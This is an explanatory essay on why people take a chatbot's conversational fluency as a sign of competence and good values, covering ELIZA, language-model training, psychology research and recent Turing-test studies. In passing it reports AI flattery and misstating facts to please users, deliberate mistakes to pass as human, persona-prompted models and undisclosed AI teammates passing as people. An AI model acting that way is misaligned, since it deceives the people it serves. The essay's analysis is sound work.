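# Why conversational fluency gets mistaken for competence and good values

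## What is the ELIZA effect, and what is being confused with what?

The ELIZA effect is people's tendency to read more understanding into a computer's words than the program behind them warrants. It is named after ELIZA, often considered the first chatbot, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the mid-1960s. ELIZA could keep up a typed conversation in English with almost no information about the world, yet some users confided in it.

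Today's chatbots run on language models, programs that developers first train to continue text, using large amounts of it, and then usually train further to converse and carry out tasks. Unlike ELIZA, these programs are often very capable, so someone who takes smooth, humanlike conversation as a sign of ability may well be right. People also take it as a sign of good character, which needs different evidence. ELIZA is still a good place to begin because its mechanism is simple enough to work through by hand.

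### How the DOCTOR script produced a reply

ELIZA was a general program that took sentences apart and reassembled them. Its replies depended on a script, a separate list of keywords and rules that anyone could rewrite. The famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist. Such therapists follow the psychologist Carl Rogers in letting the client lead, and mostly repeat the client's own statements back. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained that he chose a psychiatrist because a psychiatrist is one of the few conversational partners who can pose as knowing almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has some purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats.

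The program read each sentence from left to right and looked up every word in a dictionary of keywords (the largest one Weizenbaum had tried held about 50). As it read, it swapped the first and second person, so that "my" became "your" and "me" became "you". Keywords had ranks, and the program applied the rules for the highest-ranking one in the sentence. Each rule had a pattern for splitting the sentence into numbered pieces and a set of templates into which the program inserted one or more of those pieces.

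The script that Weizenbaum printed as an appendix makes it possible to follow a reply from his own sample conversation. The user types "My mother takes care of me." The top keyword is "my", with a rank of 2. After the swaps the sentence reads YOUR MOTHER TAKES CARE OF YOU. The first pattern listed under "my" is (0 YOUR 0 (/FAMILY) 0), where 0 stands for any number of words, including none, and /FAMILY for any word that the script tags as a family member. The sentence fits:

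| Piece | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | any words | YOUR | any words | a family word | any words |
| Sentence | (empty) | YOUR | (empty) | MOTHER | TAKES CARE OF YOU |

The program used the four templates for this pattern in rotation. It had already used the first, TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY, to answer the user's previous sentence, which also mentioned a mother. The second was WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY 5, so the program replaced the 5 with the fifth piece and printed WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY TAKES CARE OF YOU. When the user answered "My father", the third template, YOUR followed by piece 4, produced YOUR FATHER. The program gave this reply because that template was next on the list, though it reads like a therapist's tactful echo.

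When a sentence contained no keyword, the program printed a filler such as "Please go on" or reused something it had stored. Early in the same conversation, the user says that her boyfriend made her come here. "My" was the top keyword in that sentence, so the program stored a reworded copy. Much later she types only "Bullies", which matches no keyword, and the program prints the stored copy, asking whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend. The reply seems insightful. Weizenbaum pointed out in a follow-up paper, *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), that it was the only reply in the conversation that drew on anything before the user's latest line. Readers who found the rest of the conversation coherent had supplied the coherence themselves.

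### What people did with it

There is less evidence from the time than the fame of the ELIZA story suggests. In 1966 Weizenbaum reported that some users had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, but he didn't say how many. The best-known anecdote, from the 1967 paper, is about his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine. One day she asked to try it, and after typing a few sentences she said to him, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" Weizenbaum took this as evidence of the illusion of understanding. It may have been, but people also want privacy when they write in a diary, and nobody recorded her reasons.

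According to the same paper, Weizenbaum routinely told first-time users to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, to pretend they were talking to one, and never to drop the role. Retellings tend to leave out these instructions. When users did drop the role, the replies quickly got worse. Some of what looked like spontaneous belief was therefore probably cooperation.

Later versions of the story are more dramatic. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World’s First Chatbot*, the secretary "insisted" that Weizenbaum leave. Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza* merges the anecdote with the sample conversation, so the woman with the boyfriend becomes the one who wants the room to herself. Weizenbaum never identified the user in that conversation. His harshest verdict, that brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking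 in quite normal people", also came later. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* dates it to 1976. The line is not in the 1967 paper, although some scholars give that date.

The enthusiastic psychiatrists were not quite reacting to ELIZA. Colby, Watt and Gilbert published *A computer method of psychotherapy* (1966) one month after Weizenbaum's paper, and it concerned their own program. They envisaged a computer system that could handle "several hundred patients an hour" (quoted in Khullar, *Can A.I. Treat Mental Illness?*), and they expected the human therapist to stay on and become more efficient. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, had advised Weizenbaum for years, and the two lines of work developed in parallel.

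### What Weizenbaum concluded

Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that the crucial test of understanding is whether one can draw valid conclusions from what one hears, not whether one can keep a conversation going. ELIZA failed that test by design, since it discarded nearly everything the user typed. He wanted future versions to reveal their misunderstandings, whereas DOCTOR was designed to hide them. He also saw "a certain danger" in so small a program creating an illusion of understanding, and perhaps of sound judgement, when people were beginning to base important decisions on computer output.

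An example in Weizenbaum's 1967 paper shows the difference between fluency and competence. He gave a newer version of ELIZA a script for calculation. The user enters rules for the areas of circles, spheres and squares, says that a ball has a radius of 10, and asks for its area. The program checks whether to treat the ball as a circle (no), then as a sphere (yes), and prints the correct answer, 1256.6. This is much worse conversation than DOCTOR's, and the program would have responded to a sentence about the call of the sea only by saying that it did not understand. But it worked out something that the user had not typed. Weizenbaum was willing to say that such a program understood, within the limits of its purpose. He was still mild about Colby's therapeutic plans, remarking that psychotherapy was not his field and that the technical obstacles would delay them for a very long time.

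By 1976, when he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum had moved to a moral objection. Berry, in *The Limits of Computation*, quotes him as startled by how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with DOCTOR. Weizenbaum granted that computers might reach correct decisions in psychiatry or law, but his central argument was that they ought not to make them, because they would reach them on grounds that no human being should accept. That argument does not depend on anyone being fooled. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought it moralistic. According to Smithsonian magazine, he replied that using programs as psychotherapists would be moral if it cured people. McCarthy judged the programs by their results, but better results would not have changed Weizenbaum's answer, because he objected to a computer doing the job at all.

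### A research tool that became a chatbot

Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum meant ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret, and misinterpret, what a machine prints. He seems not to have set out to build a chatbot, although ELIZA is now known as one. The title of his 1966 paper describes a program "for the study of" communication between man and machine, and the paper proposes experiments in which a researcher would degrade the script step by step to find the point at which users stop believing in a human partner. An outline in his archive, for a companion paper that he never published, opens with understanding and misunderstanding between two parties.

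He did not run those experiments. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at a nearby consulting firm, wrote a copy in Lisp that spread through universities over the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet. In 1977, just as home computers arrived, a hobbyist magazine printed a version in BASIC. Nearly everyone who used ELIZA after that used a copy running DOCTOR, and the original code was not public until 2021.

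Shrager's case is persuasive about the program but weaker about the DOCTOR script. Hay (2024), in *Joseph Weizenbaum (1923-2008)*, compared the published script with two earlier drafts from the MIT archive. Between those drafts, the stock replies to "what" grew from three to nine, and Hay thinks each version was better than the last at hiding the lack of understanding. Both accounts can be true, because Weizenbaum needed a convincing illusion before he could study it.

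### Two inferences

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave the ELIZA effect its usual definition in 1995. As Berry quotes him, it is people's susceptibility to read "far more understanding than is warranted" into strings of symbols, especially words, that computers put together. Because the definition covers only unwarranted readings, someone who credits a program with an ability it has is not showing the effect, however human the program sounds. The definition is also narrower than anthropomorphism, which means attributing any human trait, such as feelings, intentions or character, to something that is not human. Popular accounts often use the two terms interchangeably.

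That looseness hides a distinction. Fluency is how smooth, grammatical, well organised and suited to the conversation a text is, whether or not it is true. People draw two separate conclusions from fluency.

One mistake is to take fluency for competence, the ability to get things right in a domain, including on cases the questioner did not try. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how much notice a landlord must give before raising the rent. The chatbot answers in tidy paragraphs, lists the exceptions in a sensible order, and politely offers to draft a letter. The tenant cannot check the answer against the law, but sees that it is well written and relies on it.

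The other confusion is about values, and companion apps are an everyday example. Gleick's *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend* describes services that charge a monthly fee for chatbots that, in one company's advertising, "hear you, understand you, and remember you". A user who comes home after a bad day, types a few lines about it and gets a patient, kind reply may naturally feel that the chatbot is on their side. But the same kind words could come from a system tuned to keep users subscribed, so they reveal little about what it would do if the user's interests and the company's diverged.

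Competence and good values are easily confused. Gleick's main example is the biologist Richard Dawkins, who gave the chatbot Claude the text of a novel he was writing, found its response subtle and sensitive, and came to treat it as a friend. He also concluded that it was conscious, which is a third, separate claim. A perceptive comment on a novel is some evidence of skill at reading novels. It is much weaker evidence of honesty, since flattery can be perceptive too.

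Competence and good values need to be distinguished because a system can have one without the other. It may know tenancy law well and still misstate it to please the person asking, or it may mean no harm (in whatever sense a program can) and get the law wrong. The two also have to be tested differently. Checking a system's answers tests its competence, but testing its values requires observing what it does when honesty, harm, fairness or rule-keeping is at stake, rather than what it says about them.

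### Where a modern model's fluency comes from

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the first stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous collection of books, web pages and computer code. At each position, they calculate a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. An algorithm then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to reduce the penalty slightly, and the process repeats across trillions of tokens.

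Language models become fluent early in training because grammar and tone help with nearly every prediction. But a model also predicts the last line of a calculation better if it has learned some arithmetic, and the same holds for law or chemistry. The training that makes a model fluent therefore also makes it competent, though unevenly. The penalty for wrong predictions does not separate true sentences from false ones that people often write.

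A model at this stage continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Developers next train it on sample conversations and then, typically, on ratings of which of two answers is better. In the standard method, they use many such ratings to fit a second model that gives each answer a score *r*, so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). A one-point lead, for example, means a probability of about 73%. They then adjust the language model towards answers that score highly, usually while limiting how far it moves from its starting point. Raters judge the text in front of them, so a pleasing style can raise an answer's score along with accuracy. Developers also train current models on problems that a computer can check, such as mathematics with known answers or code that has to pass tests, where good phrasing alone earns no credit.

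Weizenbaum wrote all of DOCTOR's templates himself, and the program kept only scraps of what the user typed. Modern models have no list of replies and work from the whole conversation, within their memory limit. These models follow long discussions, write working software and solve hard mathematical problems. Shrager suggested in 2024 that such models, like ELIZA, lose the thread once a conversation turns in a new direction, but that is out of date. Herbert Lin, a researcher at Stanford, told Smithsonian magazine that comparing them to ELIZA is like comparing a 747 to the Wright brothers' plane.

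This changes the nature of the mistake in the first inference. Anyone who thought DOCTOR understood anything was wrong, and reading its script was enough to show this. Someone who trusts a current model on tenancy law may be right to do so for nine questions and wrong for the tenth. The model answers all ten in the same confident prose, and there is no script to check. The second inference has changed too. DOCTOR could only print the next line, so it had almost no conduct to judge. A modern model can give advice that people act on, run programs and send messages, and training it to sound considerate does not guarantee that it will act considerately.

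## Why do people infer ability and goodwill from good conversation?

Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several mechanisms behind these two inferences, most of them before language models existed. Some explain why people believe a sentence that reads well, and others explain why people treat its source as a person, or as a well-meaning one. Each explains only part of why a good conversation leads to trust.

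### Processing fluency

Processing fluency is the ease a person feels in taking something in, and smooth text is usually easy to process. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested whether ease alone makes a statement seem true. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the type "Osorno is in Chile", half of them about obscure cities. Some appeared in blue or red, which stand out on a white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. The students judged the harder ones true about as often as chance would predict and the easier ones true more often than that, even though the colours were unrelated to the geography.

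The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. Repetition also makes a statement easier to process, and its effect is closer to half a standard deviation. The repetition effect can persist even after a warning. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes a 1992 experiment in which participants heard statements from a man and a woman, and learned that everything one of them said was false. They later judged those false statements true more often than statements they had never heard, apparently because they had forgotten who said what but still found the statements easy to process.

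These experiments used single sentences that participants had little other information about, and they measured belief in the sentence, not respect for its writer. People also seem to learn from experience that easy statements tend to be true, and they can learn the opposite. Reber and Unkelbach report a study of Unkelbach's in which one group first saw a series of statements where every easy-to-read one was false. Afterwards that group judged hard-to-read statements truer, even when the ease came from repetition instead of colour. But Unkelbach's participants could tell which statements were false, while a chatbot user often never finds out which fluent answers were wrong.

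### Grice's cooperative principle

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that hearers assume a speaker is cooperating with them. Among other things, they expect speakers to say what they believe to be true, stay relevant and be clear. Suppose Anna asks whether there is any coffee, and Ben says that the shop shuts at nine. Ben hasn't literally answered, but Anna assumes he meant his remark as a relevant reply, so she infers that there is no coffee, that the shop sells it and that she still has time to go.

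DOCTOR's users did the same when they read a therapist's purpose into its templated replies. The principle also involves assuming a little goodwill, since a hearer who expects truthful and useful remarks is already assuming something about the speaker's motives.

Grice analyzed how people work out what a speaker means, but he did not test whether they trust the speaker. A buyer can understand exactly what a used-car dealer is hinting at without believing it. Grice's analysis also assumes that there is a speaker with intentions. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue that because language ordinarily comes from people, coherent and responsive text gives an impression of a mind even to readers who know that a program produced it. They call this "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. The term describes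 the impression well, but it does not explain why some people get it more strongly than others.

### The three-factor theory of anthropomorphism

That variation was the subject of a theory that Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo published in 2007. They expected people to anthropomorphise more under three conditions:

- **Knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to fit.** This takes very little. Freire and colleagues recall the classic animation by Heider and Simmel, in which viewers saw moving triangles and circles as chasing and fearing one another. A voice or a pair of eyes can be enough, according to Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*.
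- **People want to understand and predict what is around them.** Psychologists call this effectance motivation, a term that *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, a later chapter by one of the theory's authors, traces to a 1959 paper by White. Treating a computer that keeps crashing as moody at least makes some sense of it.
- **People lack human company.** Lonely people should therefore see more humanity in pets, gadgets and chatbots.

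A chatbot plausibly meets all of these conditions. It uses ordinary language, few users know how it works, and it is available when other people are asleep. The theory is a synthesis of earlier research, though, and it is about when people see a mind, not what sort of mind they see. Someone who swears at a printer is anthropomorphising it but also thinks it is spiteful. Seeing a mind in a chatbot is therefore not enough to explain why people think it is competent and well-meaning.

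### Politeness to computers

Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, argued that people can treat a computer socially without seeing any mind in it. In the experiments they reviewed, people applied gender stereotypes to computers, were polite to them and returned their favours. Nass and Moon rejected anthropomorphism as the explanation and argued that people follow social rules "mindlessly", out of habit. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that people did so even while denying that computers warranted such treatment. Reeves and Nass made the boldest version of the claim in *The Media Equation*, arguing that people treat computers and television as real people and places.

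The best-known experiment dates from 1994. A desktop computer taught each participant 20 facts about American culture, gave a 12-question test, reported that 8 answers were right and praised its own teaching. The participant then rated the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. People tend to rate a teacher more kindly when the teacher is the one asking, and participants did the same with the computer, giving it an average of 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other. Each group had only ten people.

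Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and found no difference between the groups, which both averaged 5.7. A 2020 attempt with robots had also failed, according to a replication record for Nass, Moon and Carney's *Are People Polite to Computers* (1999). Heyselaar suspects that the effect depends on novelty and will fade for chatbots too, but the 2023 study did not test this. Heyselaar also mentions that both groups may have been polite because people now expect machines to share data. Both averages are close to the "polite" average from 1994, but comparing raw scores from two countries almost thirty years apart proves little.

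The failed replication is limited evidence about chatbots because the experimenters had removed every human touch they could. The computer never used the word "I", which chatbots use constantly. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* therefore predicts that the older findings will hold for language models, but does not test this. Being polite to a machine is also different from being impressed by a polite one. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites evidence that users' own politeness towards AI fades faster than politeness between humans, but that they still find polite systems more trustworthy.

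*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled 146 studies comparing artificial and human partners that performed equally well. People rated the artificial partners as less competent (by 0.46 standard deviations) and less likeable (0.35), and behaved less generously towards them (0.65), but relied on them almost as much (a difference of 0.02). The studies appeared between 2003 and 2024 and covered robots and simple programs as well as chatbots, so the averages may not apply to today's systems.

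Beliefs about the source also matter, which is hard to explain by habit alone. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 492 participants. AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when the researchers had labelled it as human.

### Warmth and competence

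Research on first impressions covers some of what theories of anthropomorphism leave out. The psychologist Susan Fiske and colleagues argued in 2007 that people judge one another mainly on warmth (whether someone means well) and competence (whether they can act on their intentions). *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, 2026) describes how marketing researchers extended this scheme from people to automated customer service, arguing that the more human an agent seems, the warmer and more competent it appears.

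If that is right, one conversation can feed both impressions. A clear answer suggests competence, and "I'm sorry, that sounds stressful" suggests warmth. People can still form one impression without the other, and perceived character may involve more than warmth. In *The Right Kind of Human-Like*, Ischen, Wang and Smit (2026) analysed how 373 participants rated chatbots and found that judgements of personality split into competence, warmth and morality. A customer may therefore find a chatbot friendly without thinking it principled. The ratings measure impressions and cannot show whether those impressions are correct.

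### When impressive prose backfires

Using needlessly long words can count against a writer. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, polled 110 Stanford students, and 86% admitted using complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. He then tested whether this works by taking excerpts from six applications to study English literature and replacing the nouns, verbs and adjectives with the longest synonyms in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. Seventy-one students decided whether to admit the applicant and rated how sure they were, and the two answers were combined into a score from −7 to 7. The original excerpts averaged 0.67, and the versions with longer words averaged −2.1.

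Substituting words mechanically may have made the essays worse, so Oppenheimer tried two other designs. Students who read the plainer of two published translations of Descartes rated the author as more intelligent, whether or not they knew who the author was. When he shortened the long words in a sociology abstract, the author's rating rose from 4.26 to 4.80 out of 7. The three results agree, but each is weak. If wording made no difference, differences this large would still occur roughly 9%, 6% and 5% of the time, going by the printed statistics. In a fourth experiment, a hard-to-read font was enough to make an author seem less intelligent, which supports the processing fluency explanation.

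Bureaucratic prose had a different effect in a 1993 study by Chartprasert. Readers thought bureaucratic writers were more knowledgeable than plain writers but no more trustworthy, according to the summary in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). This need not contradict Oppenheimer, since knowledge and intelligence are different things to rate. Oppenheimer also mentions a reason, taken from Grice, why difficult prose might sometimes impress: readers who assume that the writer is being as clear as possible will conclude that the ideas themselves are hard. The difference between the ratings for knowledge and trustworthiness is the more telling part of Chartprasert's result.

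### Why the inference works among humans

Inferring ability from a person's fluent explanation is usually sensible. A person generally has to know how a mortgage works to explain it in order, without long pauses, and then answer questions, while someone who is bluffing runs out of things to say. Freire and colleagues recount that Descartes went further and thought that using words aptly in any situation was the only reliable outward sign of thought. No machine could use words that way for more than three centuries afterwards.

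Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what the inference depends on:

P(competent | fluent) = P(fluent | competent) × P(competent) ÷ P(fluent)

P(competent | fluent) is the probability that a speaker is competent given that they were fluent, and P(fluent) is the probability that any speaker, competent or not, is fluent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all speakers on some subject are competent, and that 80% of the competent speakers and 20% of the incompetent ones explain it fluently. Now suppose that a model is competent on half of a range of subjects and writes fluently 98% of the time, whether or not it is competent.

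| Out of 100 | Competent and fluent | Incompetent and fluent | Competent, among the fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speakers | 40 | 10 | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Subjects put to the model | 49 | 49 | 49 of 98 (50%) |

Hearing a fluent human should raise a listener's confidence from 50% to 80%, because the ratio between the two rates of fluency is four to one for the humans. For the model the ratio is one to one, so reading a fluent answer from it should leave confidence at 50%. A user who applies the human ratio to the model will be 80% confident when 50% is right. The model's 98% rate of fluency is invented too, but a high figure is realistic. *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans* (Peter, West and Riemer, 2025) concludes that the latest chatbots match or exceed most humans at communicating.

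Reber and Unkelbach applied the same rule to processing fluency and defended ease as a guide to truth. They assumed that repetition makes true and false statements equally easy to process, which is the one-to-one case again. They argue that relying on ease is then justified as long as most of the statements a person meets are true, and in their illustration 90% are. But if true and false statements are equally easy to process, ease adds nothing, because the statements were already 90% likely to be true. Similarly, a fluent answer from a model may well deserve trust, but the reason has to be the model's record on questions of that kind.

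### The same reasoning for goodwill

Even among humans, considerate talk is weaker evidence of goodwill than knowledgeable talk is of ability. Explaining mortgages well takes knowledge, but people with bad intentions can choose to sound kind, and con artists have a strong incentive to. Sounding kind for years is harder, and friends and colleagues eventually see how a person acts when kindness is inconvenient. Suppose that 75% of well-meaning people seem considerate in a first conversation, as do 50% of everyone else. If half of all people mean well, a considerate manner raises the probability of goodwill from 50% to only 60% (37.5 out of 62.5).

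For a model, goodwill means acting well when it matters, but developers can train a considerate tone directly. If that training produces the tone 98% of the time whether or not the model has goodwill, the probability that a considerate-sounding model has goodwill stays at 50%, as it did for competence.

### Where the example oversimplifies

The example treats competence as all or nothing. A person who explains one part of a subject well probably knows the neighbouring parts, but this is less safe to assume of a model. The example also counts only style, leaving out the evidence a reader gets from noticing that an answer contradicts itself, or from asking a follow-up question and checking the reply. It also considers only one model. Across models, fluency can indicate competence, since a program that cannot write coherent sentences probably cannot answer legal questions either. Comparing fluency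 stops helping once every available model writes well.

Fluency is an imperfect sign of ability in people, too. Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, report that a familiar accent and legible handwriting make a message easier to process. Neither requires any knowledge of the subject, so an expert with an unfamiliar accent may get less credit than an amateur with a familiar one.

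A model might write fluently somewhat more often when it is competent than when it is not. If the rates were 98% and 90%, seeing fluent writing would raise a reader's estimate of the chance that the model is competent from 50% to only about 52%. If the model visibly hesitated whenever it lacked competence, users could judge its competence much better from how it writes.

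## What does passing the Turing test show?

In the Turing test, an interrogator converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a human. It is the best-known proposal for treating conversation as evidence of intelligence. It is stricter than everyday chat because the interrogator is suspicious and can ask anything. Language models have now passed the standard version. How much this shows about their competence depends on what the interrogators asked and what they based their choices on.

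### Turing's proposal

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, opened with the question "Can machines think?" He argued that defining "machine" and "think" by ordinary usage would mean settling the question with something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. He replaced it with a closely related question in clearer words, based on a parlour game. In the game, a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer typed questions from an interrogator, who has to say which is which. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

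In the version researchers now treat as standard, a machine and a person of either sex each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out that this figure is part of his prediction, though people sometimes mistake it for the test's pass mark.

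A machine could play Turing's original game well by hiding its competence. In the sample dialogue in Turing's 1950 paper, the imagined witness declines to write a sonnet and solves a chess problem. Asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, it pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Later in the paper, Turing wrote that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

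Turing's best argument for the test compares it to a viva voce, an oral examination that shows whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks the writer of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The writer replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner says that "a winter's day" would scan, but the writer objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner brings up Christmas, the writer answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one. The writer could not have memorised these replies, because each depends on an unexpected question. Weizenbaum similarly judged understanding by whether one can draw valid conclusions from what one hears.

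The philosopher Jack Copeland, introducing Turing's paper, stresses that Turing offered a criterion for thinking, not a definition of it. A machine might think in its own way and still fail because judges could tell it from a person. Failing the test therefore proves little, and the debate is about what passing proves.

### Why a third player makes the test harder

Many experiments have used a simpler game with two players, in which the interrogator talks to one witness and says whether it is human. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, give two reasons why this version should be easier for a machine to pass. First, the interrogator has to compare the machine with a mental picture of how people talk instead of with an actual person. Second, an interrogator who doesn't know how many of the witnesses are machines may call nearly all of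 them human.

Two-party scores are also harder to interpret. In an earlier two-party study by Jones and Bergen, interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 49.7% of the time and real people 66% of the time, as Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?*, so GPT-4 did worse than people despite scoring near 50%. In a three-party test, the interrogator must choose one witness over the other, so the machine's rate and the human's add up to 100%, and 50% means that the two did equally well. Interrogators in earlier three-party tests correctly identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

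### Jones and Bergen's experiment

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator typed to both witnesses at once on a split screen. After up to five minutes, they chose the one they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. A typical conversation had only eight messages.

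The machine witnesses were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Llama 3.1 from Meta, and a version of ELIZA running the DOCTOR script. Jones and Bergen gave the language models one of two prompts, written instructions that a model receives before the conversation. The plain prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. It also supplied the rules, recent news and facts that the human participants would know. The persona prompt added a character to play, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Over 1,023 games, interrogators chose the machine as the human at these rates:

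| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The interrogators were not simply guessing, which could also produce a 50% score, since they identified the human in 77% of the games against ELIZA. Both groups chose GPT-4.5 with the persona more often than they chose the actual human, and the difference was statistically significant. Turing's forecast implies that a machine would be chosen at least 30% of the time, and GPT-4.5 and Llama reached that threshold even with the plain prompt.

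Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of 15 minutes each, with 205 new online participants. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Interrogators chose GPT-5 with the persona as the human in 59% of games, Llama with the persona in 56%, and ELIZA in 17%. Tripling the time made ELIZA easier to spot but did not make the language models reliably detectable. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model also passed a three-party test in Finnish, although only 36 people completed it.

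### Why the persona mattered

GPT-4.5's score rose from 36% under one prompt to 73% under the other. Its knowledge and reasoning ability were the same under both, so they cannot explain the increase. The change in prompt altered how it presented itself. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and that they could appear humanlike but were less able to work out what that required.

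Jones and Bergen think the persona was more than an easy trick, because a machine that passes must seem more human than half of the real people it competes with. Playing a character through an unpredictable conversation takes skill, and DOCTOR's templates could not do it. But the contest was slightly uneven, because the researchers chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models, while the human witnesses had no similar coaching. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have done as well if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

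The interrogators also tested manner more than ability. They made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their choices, they most often mentioned linguistic style (27%), such as a typo, or the flow of the conversation (23%). Some said they could "just tell".

Interrogators were most often right when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model ignore its instructions. They were also more accurate when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something. Interrogators rarely used these methods, and those who did may have been better interrogators anyway.

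Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed unlike a modern AI system, so gullibility alone does not explain its scores. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude." They were comparing ELIZA with what they expected of both people and machines, and its bad conversation counted in its favour. A helpful, knowledgeable and perfectly organised answer could have counted against GPT-4o for the same reason. The test therefore partly measures interrogators' expectations, and its results may shift as those expectations change.

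### Imitating a friend and joining a team

Wellyanto and colleagues asked whether a machine could imitate a particular person in a chat with people who knew that person. They built a system from ten years of one author's messages and tested it on 20 friends and colleagues. Each interrogator chatted with two anonymous participants about a set problem, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and then chose the one they believed was the author.

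Interrogators chose the real author over the system in 13 of 20 rounds, but they chose the system over a friend pretending to be the author in 7 of 10. Guessing alone could easily have produced either result, as Wellyanto and colleagues acknowledge. The set topics were also meant to rule out questions that might have exposed the system, such as what the interrogator gave the author for a birthday. The study makes it plausible that a machine can imitate an acquaintance's way of writing, but the samples are too small to show how well.

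Outside the laboratory, people usually don't know to look for a machine. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put undisclosed AI agents into online teams of three. The teams ranked items for survival, wrote creatively or discussed an ethical dilemma. Afterwards, 786 participants made 1,572 judgements about whether a teammate was human. They labelled AI teammates as AI 31.7% of the time and human teammates as AI 27.6% of the time.

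Psychologists summarise such results with a sensitivity score:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here the hit rate is 31.7% and the false-alarm rate is 27.6%, and z converts each into a position on the normal curve. A score of 0 means the judge cannot tell the difference, and a score of 1 corresponds to about 69% correct answers for an unbiased judge. The participants scored 0.117, or about 52% correct, which was not reliably different from guessing.

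A computer analysis of the conversations separated the AI agents from the humans with high accuracy, but people relied on quick replies, fluency or a scripted feel, which had little to do with who was human. Their trust depended more on how agreeable a teammate was than on whether that teammate was human. Yan and colleagues instructed some of the AI agents to be supportive and others to be contrarian, and participants rated their trust in the supportive ones at 5.57 out of 7 and in the contrarian ones at 4.87. That gap is almost three times the one between human teammates (5.47) and AI teammates overall (5.22).

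### Is the test a sensible measure of intelligence?

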